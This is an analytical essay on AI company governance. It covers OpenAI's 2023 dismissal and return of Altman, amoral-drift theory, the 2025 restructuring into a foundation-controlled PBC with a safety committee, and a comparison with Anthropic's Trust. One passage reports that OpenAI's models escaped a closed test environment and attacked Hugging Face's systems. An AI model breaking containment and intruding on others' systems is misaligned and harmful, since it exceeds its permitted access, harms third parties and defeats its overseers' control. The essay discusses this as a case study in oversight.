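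OpenAI also capped investors' returns at a multiple of what they had put in, up to a hundred times, with anything more going to the nonprofit. This was a loose restriction. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025), a chapter published by the Harvard Law Review, calculates that a hundredfold cap on Microsoft's $13 billion investment would only have taken effect at $1.3 trillion. OpenAI also reserved licences to artificial general intelligence (AGI) for the nonprofit and "the rest of humanity", whatever investors' returns. It defined AGI as AI that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work.

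OpenAI warned investors that they might lose all their money and that it would be wise to regard the investment as made "in the spirit of a donation", since nobody knew what role money would play in a world with AGI. The subsidiary's duty to the mission would take "precedence over any obligation to generate a profit".

Like other directors, nonprofit directors owe duties of care and loyalty. Because a nonprofit has no stockholders, they owe these duties to its charitable purpose. Their duty is simpler than the balancing duty of a PBC's directors.

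| | OpenAI's nonprofit board in 2023 | The board of a Delaware PBC |
|---|---|---|
| What directors must do | Pursue the charitable mission | Balance stockholders' money, the interests of people affected and the stated public benefit |
| Investors' losses | Matter only if they affect the mission | Always count as a cost |
| Who can normally sue over this duty | Other directors and the state attorney general | Stockholders with a large enough holding |

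Before letting the company collapse, a PBC's directors would have to consider that its stockholders would lose everything, whereas OpenAI's directors only had to believe in good faith, after proper thought, that the mission required letting it collapse. Investors could still have sued for breach of contract, but they had accepted documents that put the mission first.

OpenAI also allowed only a minority of its directors to have a financial interest in the business. Ilya Sutskever, a director and the chief scientist, had a stake that was worth about $5 billion by November 2025.

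### Five days in November

The board had six members. Altman, Sutskever and Brockman (the chair) worked for OpenAI. The other three were Helen Toner, an AI researcher at Georgetown University; Tasha McCauley, a scientist at the RAND Corporation; and Adam D'Angelo, a former Facebook executive. Sutskever and the three outsiders voted to dismiss Altman.

The board told Sam Altman at noon on Friday, in a video call without Greg Brockman, that he was no longer chief executive or a director. It announced publicly that he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board", which had made it harder for the board to do its job, but gave no examples. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive. Microsoft learned of the decision a few minutes before the public did, and Brockman quit the same day.

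Over the weekend Microsoft, the venture firm Thrive Capital and OpenAI's own senior managers pressed for Altman's return. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told the directors that it "cannot be your duty to allow the company to die". One director replied that destroying the company "could be consistent with the board's mission". On Sunday the board replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, who had run the streaming site Twitch, and told employees that dismissing Altman was the only way to defend the mission. Microsoft then announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI research team at the company.

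By Monday, 700 of OpenAI's 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to follow them to Microsoft unless the board resigned and Altman returned. Murati and Sutskever both signed it, and Sutskever said publicly that he regretted his part in the dismissal. According to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026), the directors also met with Anthropic about a proposal under which Anthropic would merge with OpenAI and take over its leadership.

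The directors gave in late on November 21, California time. Altman returned as chief executive, though he did not rejoin the board until March 2024. D'Angelo stayed on as a director, and Bret Taylor, a technology executive, and Larry Summers, a former Treasury secretary, joined him. Toner, McCauley, Sutskever and Brockman lost their seats. Microsoft gained the right to send a nonvoting observer to board meetings, but later gave it up because of antitrust concerns.

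### Was safety a reason?

Nobody seriously disputes that sequence of events, but people disagree about whether Altman had misled the directors and whether they fired him because they were worried about safety.

Several of the people involved testified in 2026 at the trial of Musk's 2024 suit, which accused Altman and OpenAI of abandoning the charitable mission. Musk lost. Toner described "a pattern of behavior" with no single cause, involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight, according to *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’* (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026). McCauley said the directors had "real doubts" about whether they could trust what Altman told them. Sutskever had considered removing Altman for at least a year. At the board's request, he wrote a 52-page document accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives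 against one another. Murati testified that her concern was Altman "saying one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person", according to *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (Khaleej Times, 2026).

Altman rejected this description and testified that he was honest and trustworthy. He called the dismissal "an incredible betrayal", in testimony quoted by California Insider, and said he came back at the board's invitation because he cared about the mission.

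Four colleagues gave similar accounts under oath, which is good evidence that the directors sincerely distrusted him. Sutskever and Murati have both founded companies that compete with OpenAI, so their accounts call for some caution. But Sutskever still held about $7 billion of OpenAI stock when he testified, so he had little to gain by damaging its chief executive. Musk's claims concerned OpenAI's charitable purpose and his donations, so the verdict did not settle whether the accusations of dishonesty were true.

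The evidence on whether safety concerns led to the firing seems contradictory. After Altman's return, OpenAI commissioned a review by the law firm WilmerHale and published only a summary of it, in March 2024. According to Stokel-Walker, the review found that the board fired Altman because of a breakdown in trust, not because of concerns about AI safety. It also found that the directors had acted within their discretion, but that Altman's conduct did not require them to fire him.

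According to Fried and Reiter, safety was apparently at least part of the reason the board fired Altman. They cite press reports that the directors worried about how hastily Altman was turning research into products, and that the board learned of ChatGPT's release only after it happened. Altman had also clashed with Toner over a research paper in which she criticized OpenAI's approach to safety and praised Anthropic's.

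These accounts can be reconciled. No published evidence suggests that the directors dismissed Altman to stop a particular dangerous product, so the review may well be right that safety was not the immediate cause. But safety was one reason his honesty mattered so much, because directors who meet occasionally cannot check a model themselves and depend on the chief executive to tell them about its risks. McCauley testified that the directors increasingly doubted whether they were really overseeing the business, at a time when the stakes for AI safety "were going to get a lot higher", according to The Mendocino Voice (2026). Reuters reported that Sutskever told the court Altman's behaviour did not help OpenAI achieve any ambitious aim, including safe AGI.

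David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School whom Musk's lawyers paid as an expert, made the same connection. The lawyers asked him to assume that Altman had released a version of GPT-4 without a safety review and falsely told colleagues that it didn't need one. Schizer said a nonprofit board could not accept that conduct even if the model turned out to be safe, because safety was central to OpenAI's mission. His testimony is evidence of what such directors ought to do, but it isn't evidence that Altman did what the lawyers described.

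At Anthropic, trust-appointed directors who could no longer believe their chief executive would also have a legitimate reason to dismiss him, even without evidence of an unsafe model. They would have to weigh the cost to stockholders of dismissing him, but a chief executive who misleads the board also endangers them.

### The theory of amoral drift

Investors got Altman back without a lawsuit, in which they would have had a weak case. Anthropic's stockholders are in a slightly better position because they can sue over the balancing duty. OpenAI's directors had almost complete legal control, so it needs explaining why they gave in so quickly.

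*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* takes its central idea from the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales, who use the term "amoral drift" for the tendency of public companies to lose their social commitments. Suppose a bidder offers a high price for a "clean" company that it plans to make more profitable by polluting. Small shareholders may dislike the plan, but each knows their holding is too small to decide the outcome, so none feels responsible and all of them sell. Directors who want to keep their jobs foresee this, so they start polluting before a bidder appears.

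The usual remedy is to protect directors from shareholders, as OpenAI and Anthropic both did, but the Harvard chapter argues that the two companies were protecting themselves from the wrong people. AI companies pay employees and suppliers partly with stakes in future profits. An engineer on an ordinary salary tends to prefer a stable employer, since the engineer could lose a job if a gamble failed, while other people would get the profits if it succeeded. An engineer with a large stake has more reason to gamble and, unlike most investors, can also damage the company by leaving. The chapter calls people and companies in this position "superstakeholders". On its account, OpenAI's directors had shut ordinary shareholders out of power, then found that employees and Microsoft wanted profit just as much and had far more leverage.

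The chapter's account of what happened at OpenAI is admittedly speculative. The theory explains why employees and Microsoft were so powerful, but it explains less well what the employees wanted. They were asking for their chief executive back, not for a riskier product or a higher profit. Calling this amoral drift assumes that they wanted him mainly because he would make them rich.

### Employees with shares

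OpenAI's employees had money at stake. They had few opportunities to sell their shares, and investors were arranging to buy some of them when the board dismissed Altman. Some of these investors then began to withdraw and considered valuing the shares at zero. After Altman's return, the sale to Thrive went ahead in February 2024 at a price that valued OpenAI at $80 billion, up from $29 billion a year earlier. This was an increase of about 176 percent, not the nearly 300 percent given in the Harvard chapter. If the share price rose in line with the valuation, shares worth $1 million at the earlier price could be sold for about $2.8 million, but they might have become worthless if OpenAI had collapsed.

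But the 700 people who signed were not necessarily thinking mainly about their shares. Some presumably admired Altman, some resented a decision that nobody had explained to them, and some may have signed because everyone around them was signing. Sutskever signed although he had written 52 pages against Altman. He testified that he had feared OpenAI would not survive otherwise, according to CTech. Murati also signed, despite her complaints about Altman. The number of signatures showed how many people thought the company would not survive without him, which is different from how many trusted him.

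Threatening to leave also made more financial sense for employees than leaving. Moving to Microsoft might have destroyed the value of their OpenAI shares, unless Microsoft made up the loss, so their shares were safest if the board gave way first. The directors might have refused to give way, but they could not know how many employees would actually leave, and losing even half the staff would have been disastrous.

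Anthropic's employees would have much the same leverage. In June 2026, when investors valued the company at $965 billion, Fortune (2026) expected that a listing could make hundreds of them millionaires. Now that the shares are public, employees can sell without someone like Thrive arranging it, and those who have sold and diversified have less reason to panic about one board decision. But those who still hold shares can watch the price fall within minutes of an announcement, whereas OpenAI's employees had to guess what theirs were worth.

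How far employees would use this leverage probably depends on what the directors did. If they dismissed Dario Amodei, a rival could hire him the next day, and his six co-founders and many of his staff might follow him, much as Altman's colleagues were ready to do. All seven founders have made a similar move before, when they left OpenAI to start Anthropic. If the directors instead withheld a dangerous model, employees who resigned could not lawfully take it with them. They could help a competitor build something similar, but that would take time, and the directors may have wanted that delay.

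Some of the Harvard chapter's suggestions would also fit Anthropic. A company could give employees more shares after three years if it met safety targets and fewer if it did not. Directors drifting from the mission might set easy targets, so the chapter proposes an outside referee modeled on Anthropic's Trust. This would give trustees some influence over employees, the people most able to defeat them. But the chapter concedes that safety is hard to measure, and that a bonus paid after three years will not restrain a researcher whose work may cause harm in twenty years.

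A company could borrow money to pay employees in cash instead of giving them so many shares. The chapter describes two kinds of debt designed for companies with a mission. The company need not repay the first if it meets its social goals. The second carries little interest but turns into shares if the founders abandon the mission, which reduces everyone else's stake. Either would discourage employees and investors from pressing a board to change course. But few people want to lend at a loss to a company that needs tens of billions of dollars.

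### Microsoft's money, computers and job offers

Training large AI models requires enormous computing power, and OpenAI got most of it from Microsoft. Observers believe that much of Microsoft's $13 billion investment consisted of credits for using its computers. According to an interviewer cited in the Harvard chapter, Altman once said that OpenAI's work would be effectively paralysed if Microsoft cut off access to its servers.

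No published account shows that Microsoft threatened to do this, and carrying out the threat would have hurt Microsoft, which would have been one of the main losers if OpenAI had stopped working. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, testified that the company had taken "a massive dependency on OpenAI", according to GeekWire, because it could not afford to build one supercomputer for OpenAI and another for its own researchers. Microsoft's shares fell noticeably when news of the dismissal broke.

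Microsoft's most effective move was to offer jobs. Within 24 hours of the dismissal, The American Bazaar reports, Microsoft had done the legal work to set up a subsidiary that could hire Altman, Brockman and a large part of the staff. It promised places for all of them. The offer made a vague threat to resign credible, since researchers could expect to keep their colleagues and have computers powerful enough for their work. Nadella also wanted to keep Altman and Brockman from starting a new company or joining Google or Musk. "We wanted to hang on to the band," he said, according to Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI ‘amateur city’ in Musk-Altman feud*.

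The offer also undermined the director's argument that destroying OpenAI might serve its mission. If the company had simply shut down, fewer people would have been racing to build AGI. With the offer, most of its researchers would have continued the work that worried OpenAI's directors under Altman at Microsoft, whose own directors had no duty to put humanity before profit.

Microsoft had some influence over who replaced the departing directors. After the dismissal, Altman and Microsoft executives exchanged messages about possible directors. Nadella acknowledged opposing one candidate, Diane Greene, because of her ties to Google, according to Republic World's *'Amateur City': Nadella Blasts OpenAI Board*. He had no right to vote on the board's membership, but his opinion mattered because OpenAI needed Microsoft's cooperation.

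Anthropic is less dependent on any one supplier than OpenAI was. Cape Fear Advisors, in *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, describes a deal for up to a million of Google's chips, another with Amazon that press reports put at nearly $100 billion, and a contract with SpaceX for $1.25 billion a month until May 2029. Anthropic also had $131 billion on hand in October 2026, according to Mowshowitz. A supplier that disliked a decision by the Trust's directors could not easily paralyse the company alone, but a few of them could do serious damage. Either side can cancel the SpaceX contract, and both SpaceX, which now owns Musk's AI company xAI, and Google compete with Anthropic. Each would probably be glad to hire Anthropic's researchers during a crisis, as Microsoft was ready to hire OpenAI's.

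Anthropic's spending commitments also put it under a pressure that had little to do with the events of 2023. *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026) reports that it has committed $417 billion to future leases of computing power and infrastructure. Mowshowitz puts its computing commitments at roughly $800 billion. Either figure is several times its cash. Anthropic's revenue was $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, so it could afford to hold back one product for a few months. If directors halted most of its sales for a year or two, payments would still come due, and the directors might have to negotiate with suppliers whatever the Trust wanted. Amazon and Google may have more influence from being owed that much money than they would from votes.

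### The case that the directors mishandled a real power

Fried and Reiter come closest to the opposing view, that the directors had the power they needed and used it badly. They point out that OpenAI's directors had full control of the company, whereas the Ben & Jerry's directors could do little more than block decisions. OpenAI's directors still endangered investors and left the company with fewer safety-minded leaders than before, so the case is Fried and Reiter's second example of "double trouble".

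There is plenty of evidence that the directors were badly prepared. Sutskever had thought about removing Altman for a year and had discussed it with Murati "for a long time", but the board had no permanent successor ready when it voted. It chose Murati as interim chief executive without making sure that she would stand by the decision, and replaced her two days later. Sutskever avoided the internet for most of the weekend and did not know at first that Microsoft planned to hire OpenAI's staff. WilmerHale found that the directors had acted quickly, without warning the people most affected or giving Altman a chance to answer their concerns. They had not expected the firing to destabilize the company.

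The directors also hardly explained themselves. Nadella, whose company had the largest outside stake in OpenAI, spoke to board members and could not get clear answers about what Altman had done. He suspected "jealousies" and called the affair "amateur city". Employees, who knew even less, had to choose between a chief executive they worked with and directors many of them had probably never met, based on one sentence about candour. McCauley testified that the directors heard reports of Altman and Brockman telephoning employees to describe "an evil coup". The directors had a 52-page document, but they gave the staff no detailed account of their own.

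The directors may have had good reason for secrecy before the vote, since a warning to Microsoft might have reached Altman and let him organize his supporters earlier. Publishing the evidence afterwards might have exposed executives who had spoken in confidence and invited a defamation lawsuit. But these risks do not justify telling employees almost nothing for the rest of the weekend, because the directors could have described a few incidents without naming their sources, or told Nadella in private.

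A better explanation might not have been enough. Employees who had seen the evidence might still have preferred a successful chief executive they did not fully trust to a stranger from Twitch. The share sale would still have been in danger, and Microsoft would still have been hiring. But a board does not need everyone's support. If Murati and a few other senior managers had defended the decision and a third of the staff had stayed, the directors would still have had an organization to run and more room to bargain. The Harvard chapter explains why a mistake was so dangerous for the directors, but much of the reason they lost nearly everyone was their own conduct.

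A trust-appointed board at Anthropic could make all the same mistakes. The Trust's structure doesn't force directors to explain themselves to employees or choose a successor in advance. As directors of a PBC, they would at least have less legal reason to be vague about the mission. They could also turn to the trustees for help, whereas OpenAI's outside directors had nobody in that position. The trustees could find a possible successor and take advice beforehand, as long as they left the decision to the directors.

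### Did the dismissal backfire?

Gioino quotes Fried as saying that the directors "achieved the exact opposite of their mission, as they saw it", though Fried did not call them bad people or say they had done the wrong thing. Altman stayed, while the directors most concerned about safety left, followed by prominent researchers. Rosie Campbell, a former OpenAI employee, testified that the new directors lacked their predecessors' experience with safety. In 2024 OpenAI disbanded her team, which prepared for the risks of AGI, and another team that worked on keeping advanced AI under human control.

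The claim that investors suffered is weaker. They came close to losing a great deal, but the company was worth far more three months later than it had been a year earlier, and by May 2026 it was worth $852 billion. Fried and Reiter write that the guardians harmed investors "or at least endangered" them, and the second description fits better.

It is also hard to know how much of the later loss of safety staff the dismissal caused. Sutskever and Murati had serious complaints about Altman long before November 2023, so they might have left anyway. The dismissal probably hastened their departures, because it brought those complaints into the open and ended with Altman still in charge. But it should be compared with the directors doing nothing about a chief executive they did not believe, and OpenAI might then have lost safety staff too, though more quietly. Directors appointed by investors might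 have avoided the crisis, as Fried and Reiter suppose, but they might also have tolerated Altman's conduct as long as the company kept growing.

### The same revolt at Anthropic

Suppose all four trust-appointed directors voted to dismiss Dario Amodei as chief executive and the other three directors opposed them. The vote would succeed, but he would remain on the board, because directors of a Delaware corporation cannot remove one another and the founders control the vote for his seat. He could therefore argue against his dismissal at the next board meeting. OpenAI's directors, by contrast, could remove Altman both as chief executive and as a director.

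A change of mind like Sutskever's would also matter more at Anthropic. Once Altman and Brockman had gone, OpenAI's board had only four members, so the other three could still outvote him. If one of Anthropic's four trust-appointed directors changed sides, a majority of the full board would favour bringing Amodei back. The trustees might replace that director, but they would need to act before the board voted again.

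Anthropic's structure is sturdier in another respect. OpenAI's employees could end the dispute by forcing a few directors to resign, because no separate body could appoint replacements. The directors chose their own successors, and had to negotiate the choice while the company was collapsing. If the four directors elected by Anthropic's trustees resigned under the same pressure, the trustees could elect four more who held the same view. Employees would also have to persuade the trustees, or help gather the votes for a stockholder override.

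Fried told Gioino that he expects this possibility to make the trustees "back off" from any plan that investors strongly dislike. The OpenAI case suggests that trustees might back off even if investors had no override, since OpenAI's investors had none and its directors gave in within five days.

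## OpenAI since October 2025: a foundation that appoints the directors of a public benefit corporation

In December 2024, a year after Altman's return, OpenAI announced a plan to end its nonprofit's control of the business. The for-profit arm would become a PBC with no cap on investors' returns, and the nonprofit would keep a minority stake and run charitable projects. Fried and Reiter infer that OpenAI hoped to weaken its guardians. They also report that SoftBank, a Japanese investor, had made new funding conditional on removing the cap.

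To restructure, OpenAI needed the cooperation of two state attorneys general, who supervise charities. Kathy Jennings of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, began a review in October 2024, and Rob Bonta of California, where it operates, was also examining the plan. After talking to both offices, OpenAI said in May 2025 that the nonprofit would stay in control. When the restructuring took effect on October 28, 2025, the nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation and the business became OpenAI Group PBC.

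### What the foundation owns and controls

The foundation received 26 percent of the PBC, Microsoft 27 percent, and employees and other investors the remaining 47 percent. The whole company was valued at $500 billion at the time, which made the foundation's stake worth about $130 billion. The foundation also holds a warrant, a right to receive more shares, that takes effect only if the share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years.

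In exchange, the nonprofit lost its claim to profits above the old cap and its special right to govern AGI. Not For Private Gain, a group that had campaigned against the original plan, calls the loss of that right "poignant" in its *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), because OpenAI had created its commercial arm only to pay for AGI that the nonprofit would govern.

Two largely matching sets of conditions set out the terms of the foundation's control. One is the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) with the nonprofit. The other is a Delaware statement, whose main terms appear in the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). Both give the foundation the "sole" power to appoint the PBC's directors, but neither uses that word about removing them. The omission matters because the PBC's charter also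 lets other stockholders remove directors. Fried and Reiter read the charter as requiring two-thirds of the votes not held by the foundation for such removals, which the charter limits to a third of the board in any 12 months.

If every share carries one vote, Microsoft originally held 36 percent of those votes, so a vote to remove a director could not reach two-thirds without it. Even if Microsoft supported the removal, the foundation would choose the replacement. Fried and Reiter reasonably conclude that the power has "little bite", though a director who expected to lose the seat might still become more cautious.

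The foundation appoints the PBC's directors through a special class of stock, Class N. As long as the foundation holds that stock, the PBC needs its written approval to change the mission, sell the company or create most kinds of new stock that vote on directors. The foundation's board may also give up the stock. The foundation must give California 21 days' notice before consenting to a change of control or to a charter amendment that reduces the stock's rights. The memorandum does not expressly mention giving up the stock, but doing so would presumably count as a change of control.

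Nearly all the foundation's directors also sit on the PBC's board, so they mostly appoint themselves. At the time of the restructuring, the only exception was Zico Kolter, a computer scientist who chairs the foundation's Safety and Security Committee. Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control "is illusory", because there was no evidence of it "ever imposing its values on the for-profit". Altman's firing in 2023 was surely such an attempt, but it failed, and he now sits on both boards.

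### The mission-only rule

The attorneys general also required OpenAI's PBC directors to consider only the mission of ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity when they decide safety and security issues. On those issues, the directors "may not consider the pecuniary interests of stockholders or any other interest", which goes further than anything in Anthropic's published charter. On everything else, they have the ordinary balancing duty.

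In May 2025, Not For Private Gain warned that the directors of a PBC would not have to put the mission first unless its charter changed their default duties. OpenAI's charter now does so, but only for safety and security. It leaves out lobbying, for example, where the company's commercial interests might also conflict with the mission.

The rule's scope depends on what counts as a safety or security issue. The memorandum includes every decision of the Safety and Security Committee but gives no general definition. Fried and Reiter think such issues arise in many AI projects. If so, directors would often have to ignore profit. OpenAI's management could read the phrase much more narrowly, and the public cannot check because the contract that sets out the committee's rights is unpublished.

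The rule excludes money from the decision, but it doesn't require caution. A director might sincerely believe that a new model will speed up medical research and save many lives, and vote to release it despite a serious risk of misuse, while considering only the mission. So the wording of the mission may matter more than Fried thinks. OpenAI dropped the word "safely" from its mission statement during the restructuring, and he told Gioino that the change was "not that consequential", since the attorneys general still require a focus on safety. They do, but the new wording would make it slightly easier for a director to justify a risky release.

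The attorneys general also held OpenAI to its Charter, a statement of principles that predates the restructuring and is separate from the PBC's corporate charter. In it, OpenAI promises that if another careful, well-intentioned project comes close to building AGI first, it will stop competing with that project and help it instead. Keeping this promise would require a large sacrifice of stockholders' interests. But the promise is not in the PBC's corporate charter, and according to Not For Private Gain, it would have to be there to bind the company legally.

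### Does the rule fit the balancing duty?

No court has ruled on whether a charter can forbid a PBC's directors to consider stockholders' financial interests. A stockholder who lost money because of a delayed release could argue that it cannot, because a charter may not contradict a statute and the statute requires the directors of every PBC to balance those interests with others. On this argument, directors cannot meet that duty if they are forbidden to consider stockholders' interests at all.

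The memorandum describes the rule as consistent with section 141(a), which lets a charter depart from the usual principle that the board runs the company. But that section concerns who exercises the board's powers and contains no statement that a charter may instruct directors to disregard stockholders. In Trados, Laster noticed the same gap and declined to decide whether a charter could change whom the directors serve.

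OpenAI could reasonably reply that the rule is itself the result of balancing, since its charter introduces the rule with the words "having considered the appropriate balance". Stockholders' financial interests count in most of the company's business and give way only in the one area where the danger to others is greatest. The statute requires directors to run the business in a balanced manner, and arguably they can do that by following a sensible general rule instead of weighing everything afresh each time. Laster said any such change must be explicit. The charter states this one explicitly, and investors could read it before buying.

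The reply is persuasive for a six-month delay. It is weaker if the directors permanently shut down most of the business, because stockholders' interests would then have no weight in the decision that cost them the most. The PBC statute also refers to a director's "decision", which suggests that a court might look for balancing in each one. A judge troubled by this could uphold the rule but interpret "safety and security" narrowly, which seems more likely than striking the rule down.

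If a court struck out the rule, directors who had relied on it would fall back on the PBC safe harbor, which protects only informed decisions. If they had followed the rule so strictly that they never asked what a delay would cost, they might have failed to inform themselves about one of the three interests. A careful board could have management put an estimate of that cost in the file and record that the estimate played no part in the vote. That would look odd, but it would give the directors evidence that they had informed themselves.

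The directors would probably not owe damages either way. OpenAI's charter contains the usual exculpation clause, and adds that directors who comply with the mission-only rule breach no duty and have no "liability whatsoever". That added protection should not cover a director who delayed a model to help a rival whose shares the director owned, because the director would have considered something besides the mission.

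### The committee that can stop a release

Stokel-Walker reports that under OpenAI's safety policy, an internal advisory group assesses a new model's risks, and the chief executive or someone he designates decides whether it is safe enough to release. The Safety and Security Committee, whose members are directors of the foundation, can overrule that decision. It can require safeguards or halt a release even if the model is within the company's risk limits. A contract between the foundation and the PBC is supposed to give it an effective right of approval over the PBC's safety and security decisions.

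The committee's chair cannot sit on the PBC's board, but can attend all its meetings and must receive the information its directors get. The chair therefore does not owe the duties of a PBC director, although other committee members may.

Kolter testified in May 2026, at the trial of Musk's suit against OpenAI, that "there were two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models" (quoted in Not For Private Gain, 2026). He said the committee's requests for more information had held up releases on many other occasions, and that nobody had resisted.

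Kolter's account is better evidence than a contract clause because it describes people charged with protecting the mission delaying a commercial product without a public fight. But Kolter chairs the committee himself, and he did not say which models were delayed or for how long. The delays may have been too short to cost stockholders much. He also spoke of requests, so nobody outside OpenAI knows what would happen if management refused one.

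A more serious test came that summer. On July 21, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a closed test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. About 700 AI agents took part in the attack. OpenAI took a week to realize that its own models were responsible, and did so only after Hugging Face made the attack public. On June 27, OpenAI's staff had linked suspicious activity to the tests but advised that stopping them "was not required".

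The committee's power over releases was little use here, because at least one of the models had not been released. The committee also oversees how OpenAI develops models, so it could have intervened if it had known enough. It is not public whether anyone told the committee about the earlier warning signs. Its members are part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no evidence that it had its own staff. OpenAI said that the committee would oversee its investigation of the incident.

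The group lists OpenAI as "potentially noncompliant" with the mission-only rule because of this and other incidents. That may be unfair to the directors, because a serious accident does not show that they put profit ahead of safety, and they may never have had to choose between the two. The incident is stronger evidence that a committee with extensive powers can learn too late that it needs to use them.

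In September 2026 the foundation appointed Paul Christiano, the former Anthropic trustee. He attends the PBC's board meetings as an observer without a vote. The attorneys general had given OpenAI a year to find a second foundation director, besides Kolter, who did not sit on the PBC's board, and his appointment met that deadline by about a month. (California's text asks for a "current" director of the nonprofit. Someone determined to quibble could say this meant a person already on the board in 2025.)

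Christiano can judge technical evidence for himself, which makes him unusually valuable to a foundation that depends on the company for information. But he and Kolter are still heavily outnumbered. In July the foundation had added two people to both boards, David Vélez and Robin Vince, who run companies that are significant OpenAI customers. If nobody has left since the restructuring, the foundation has 11 directors, nine of whom also sit on the PBC's board.

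### Who can enforce the mission

OpenAI differs from an ordinary PBC in that public officials, not just stockholders, can go to court. Under Delaware law, the attorney general represents the people a nonprofit is meant to benefit, which for OpenAI means everyone. She could sue the foundation's directors for neglecting their duty to the mission, for example if they kept PBC directors who ignored safety or let the committee approve a dangerous model for commercial reasons.

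Bonta's office can also enforce a contract, which neither side can end alone. The state court in San Francisco hears any disputes. Senior executives must be available to meet his office every quarter, and members of a foundation committee must be available twice a year. When the foundation gives notice of a major change, his office can hire experts at the foundation's expense. The PBC must also publish an annual report on its mission, which is more than Delaware's statute requires.

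This enforcement has limits. California's agreement is with the nonprofit, so the attorney general can most directly influence the PBC through the foundation. Fried and Reiter also doubt that the attorneys general will have the resources or political strength to take on OpenAI. State officials also care about local jobs. The memorandum opens with praise for the thousands of jobs OpenAI has created in California, and the foundation must give notice before agreeing to move either headquarters out of the state. In the Hershey case, Pennsylvania's attorney general used his power over a charity to protect a town's jobs. An official who is supposed to represent humanity might similarly hesitate to stop a product if many voters' jobs depended on it.

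The foundation is the quickest enforcer, since it can replace the PBC's directors without proving wrongdoing. It could also sue them as a stockholder, because its 26 percent stake is far above the 2 percent that section 367 requires, but most of the directors it would be suing also sit on its own board.

Other stockholders can enforce the balancing duty if they hold at least 2 percent of OpenAI's shares, a stake worth about $17 billion at the $852 billion valuation of May 2026. A stockholder who cared about safety might accuse the directors of breaking the charter by considering profit in a safety decision. It is unclear whether the 2 percent minimum would apply to that claim, and the plaintiff would need to find out what the directors had been thinking.

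Elon Musk, who had given OpenAI $38 million in its early years, tried to enforce its mission as a donor. In 2024 he sued for breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment, arguing that Altman and Brockman had turned a charity into a business for private gain. After three weeks of testimony, a nine-person jury took less than two hours to reject his claims on May 18, 2026. The verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted it the same day, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026).

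Musk lost because he sued too late. The time limit was three years, and the jury did not rule on whether OpenAI had violated its original nonprofit structure (Fortune, 2026). The verdict therefore neither approved the restructuring nor established that a donor who sued in time would lose. Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* reports that Musk called the reason "a calendar technicality" and said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. The judge suggested that Musk would find an appeal difficult. There appeared to be no appeal ruling by early December.

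A time limit on lawsuits is a particular problem for anyone trying to protect a company's mission, because the company can drift away from it gradually. A donor who waits for clear evidence before suing may miss the deadline. Regular meetings with an attorney general are a better way to notice gradual change, if someone in the office is watching for it.

### Are the guardians any more constrained?

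Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit law at UCLA, told Stokel-Walker that the terms protect the mission better than earlier proposals, which would have left the nonprofit mostly handing out grants. She worries most about the overlap between the boards. Directors who serve on both will find it "hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits", she said. She also said that outsiders can hardly judge how well the company is governed, because it has to publish so little.

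Jesse Fried, speaking about protection for investors, told Gioino that the guardians are "not really constrained any more than the directors were constrained in 2023". The foundation's directors still choose their own successors and control the business. Their new duties as PBC directors let them give up profit in most decisions and require them to ignore it in some.

Aprill and Fried can both be right, because she asks whether the guardians will resist investors and he asks whether investors could stop them. Fried does not expect trouble soon. He and Reiter argue that the current directors were presumably chosen to behave differently from those of 2023, that OpenAI's rivals have caught up, and that engineers could take an abandoned project elsewhere. They worry that different people will hold the same powers in twenty years.

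Fried is largely right about the law, but he may understate one change. Shopifreaks' *OpenAI changed its bylaws in 2025* (2026), a trade newsletter's account of documents from the Musk trial, says that dismissing the chief executive now requires the votes of two-thirds of the PBC's non-employee directors. If that is accurate and the PBC's board has eight such directors, six would have to agree. The rule would not have prevented Altman's dismissal in 2023, when all three outside directors voted against him, but two-thirds would be harder to get on a larger board. The foundation could still replace directors who refused to dismiss the chief executive.

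As at the Danish foundations, the directors may hold back more because of money than because of any legal duty, since a costly delay would leave the foundation less to spend on medical research or AI safety. The foundation's warrant gives them another reason to hurry. A tenfold rise from $500 billion would make the company worth roughly $5 trillion, before counting any new shares, and Not For Private Gain warns that the 15-year deadline could bias the committee towards releasing models quickly. The mission-only rule forbids the directors to consider stockholders' financial interests, but a director could easily describe the foundation's own losses as harm to the mission.

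OpenAI is also planning to sell shares to the public, reportedly in 2027 or sooner. Fried told Gioino that if the structure lowered the share price, he would not be surprised to see OpenAI ask the attorneys general to loosen the agreement. They could agree to that without asking anyone else. Not For Private Gain wants OpenAI to confirm that the foundation's appointment power and the committee's contract will both survive a listing. A listing would also let any investor with $2 million in shares sue over the balancing duty, so a court might soon have to decide whether the mission-only rule is valid.

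### How the foundation differs from Anthropic's Trust

| | OpenAI Foundation | Anthropic's Trust |
|---|---|---|
| Financial stake | About 26 percent, plus a warrant | None |
| Directors it appoints | All | Four of seven |
| Overlap with the company's board | Nearly all its directors | None of its trustees |
| Major transactions | Can veto many of them | Gets advance notice of some |
| Directors' duty on safety | Consider only the mission | Balance all three interests |
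| Public officials who can enforce the mission | Attorneys general of California and Delaware | None with a comparable role |
| Investors' power over the arrangement | Can remove up to a third of the company's directors a year | May be able to end it by a large majority, on unpublished terms |

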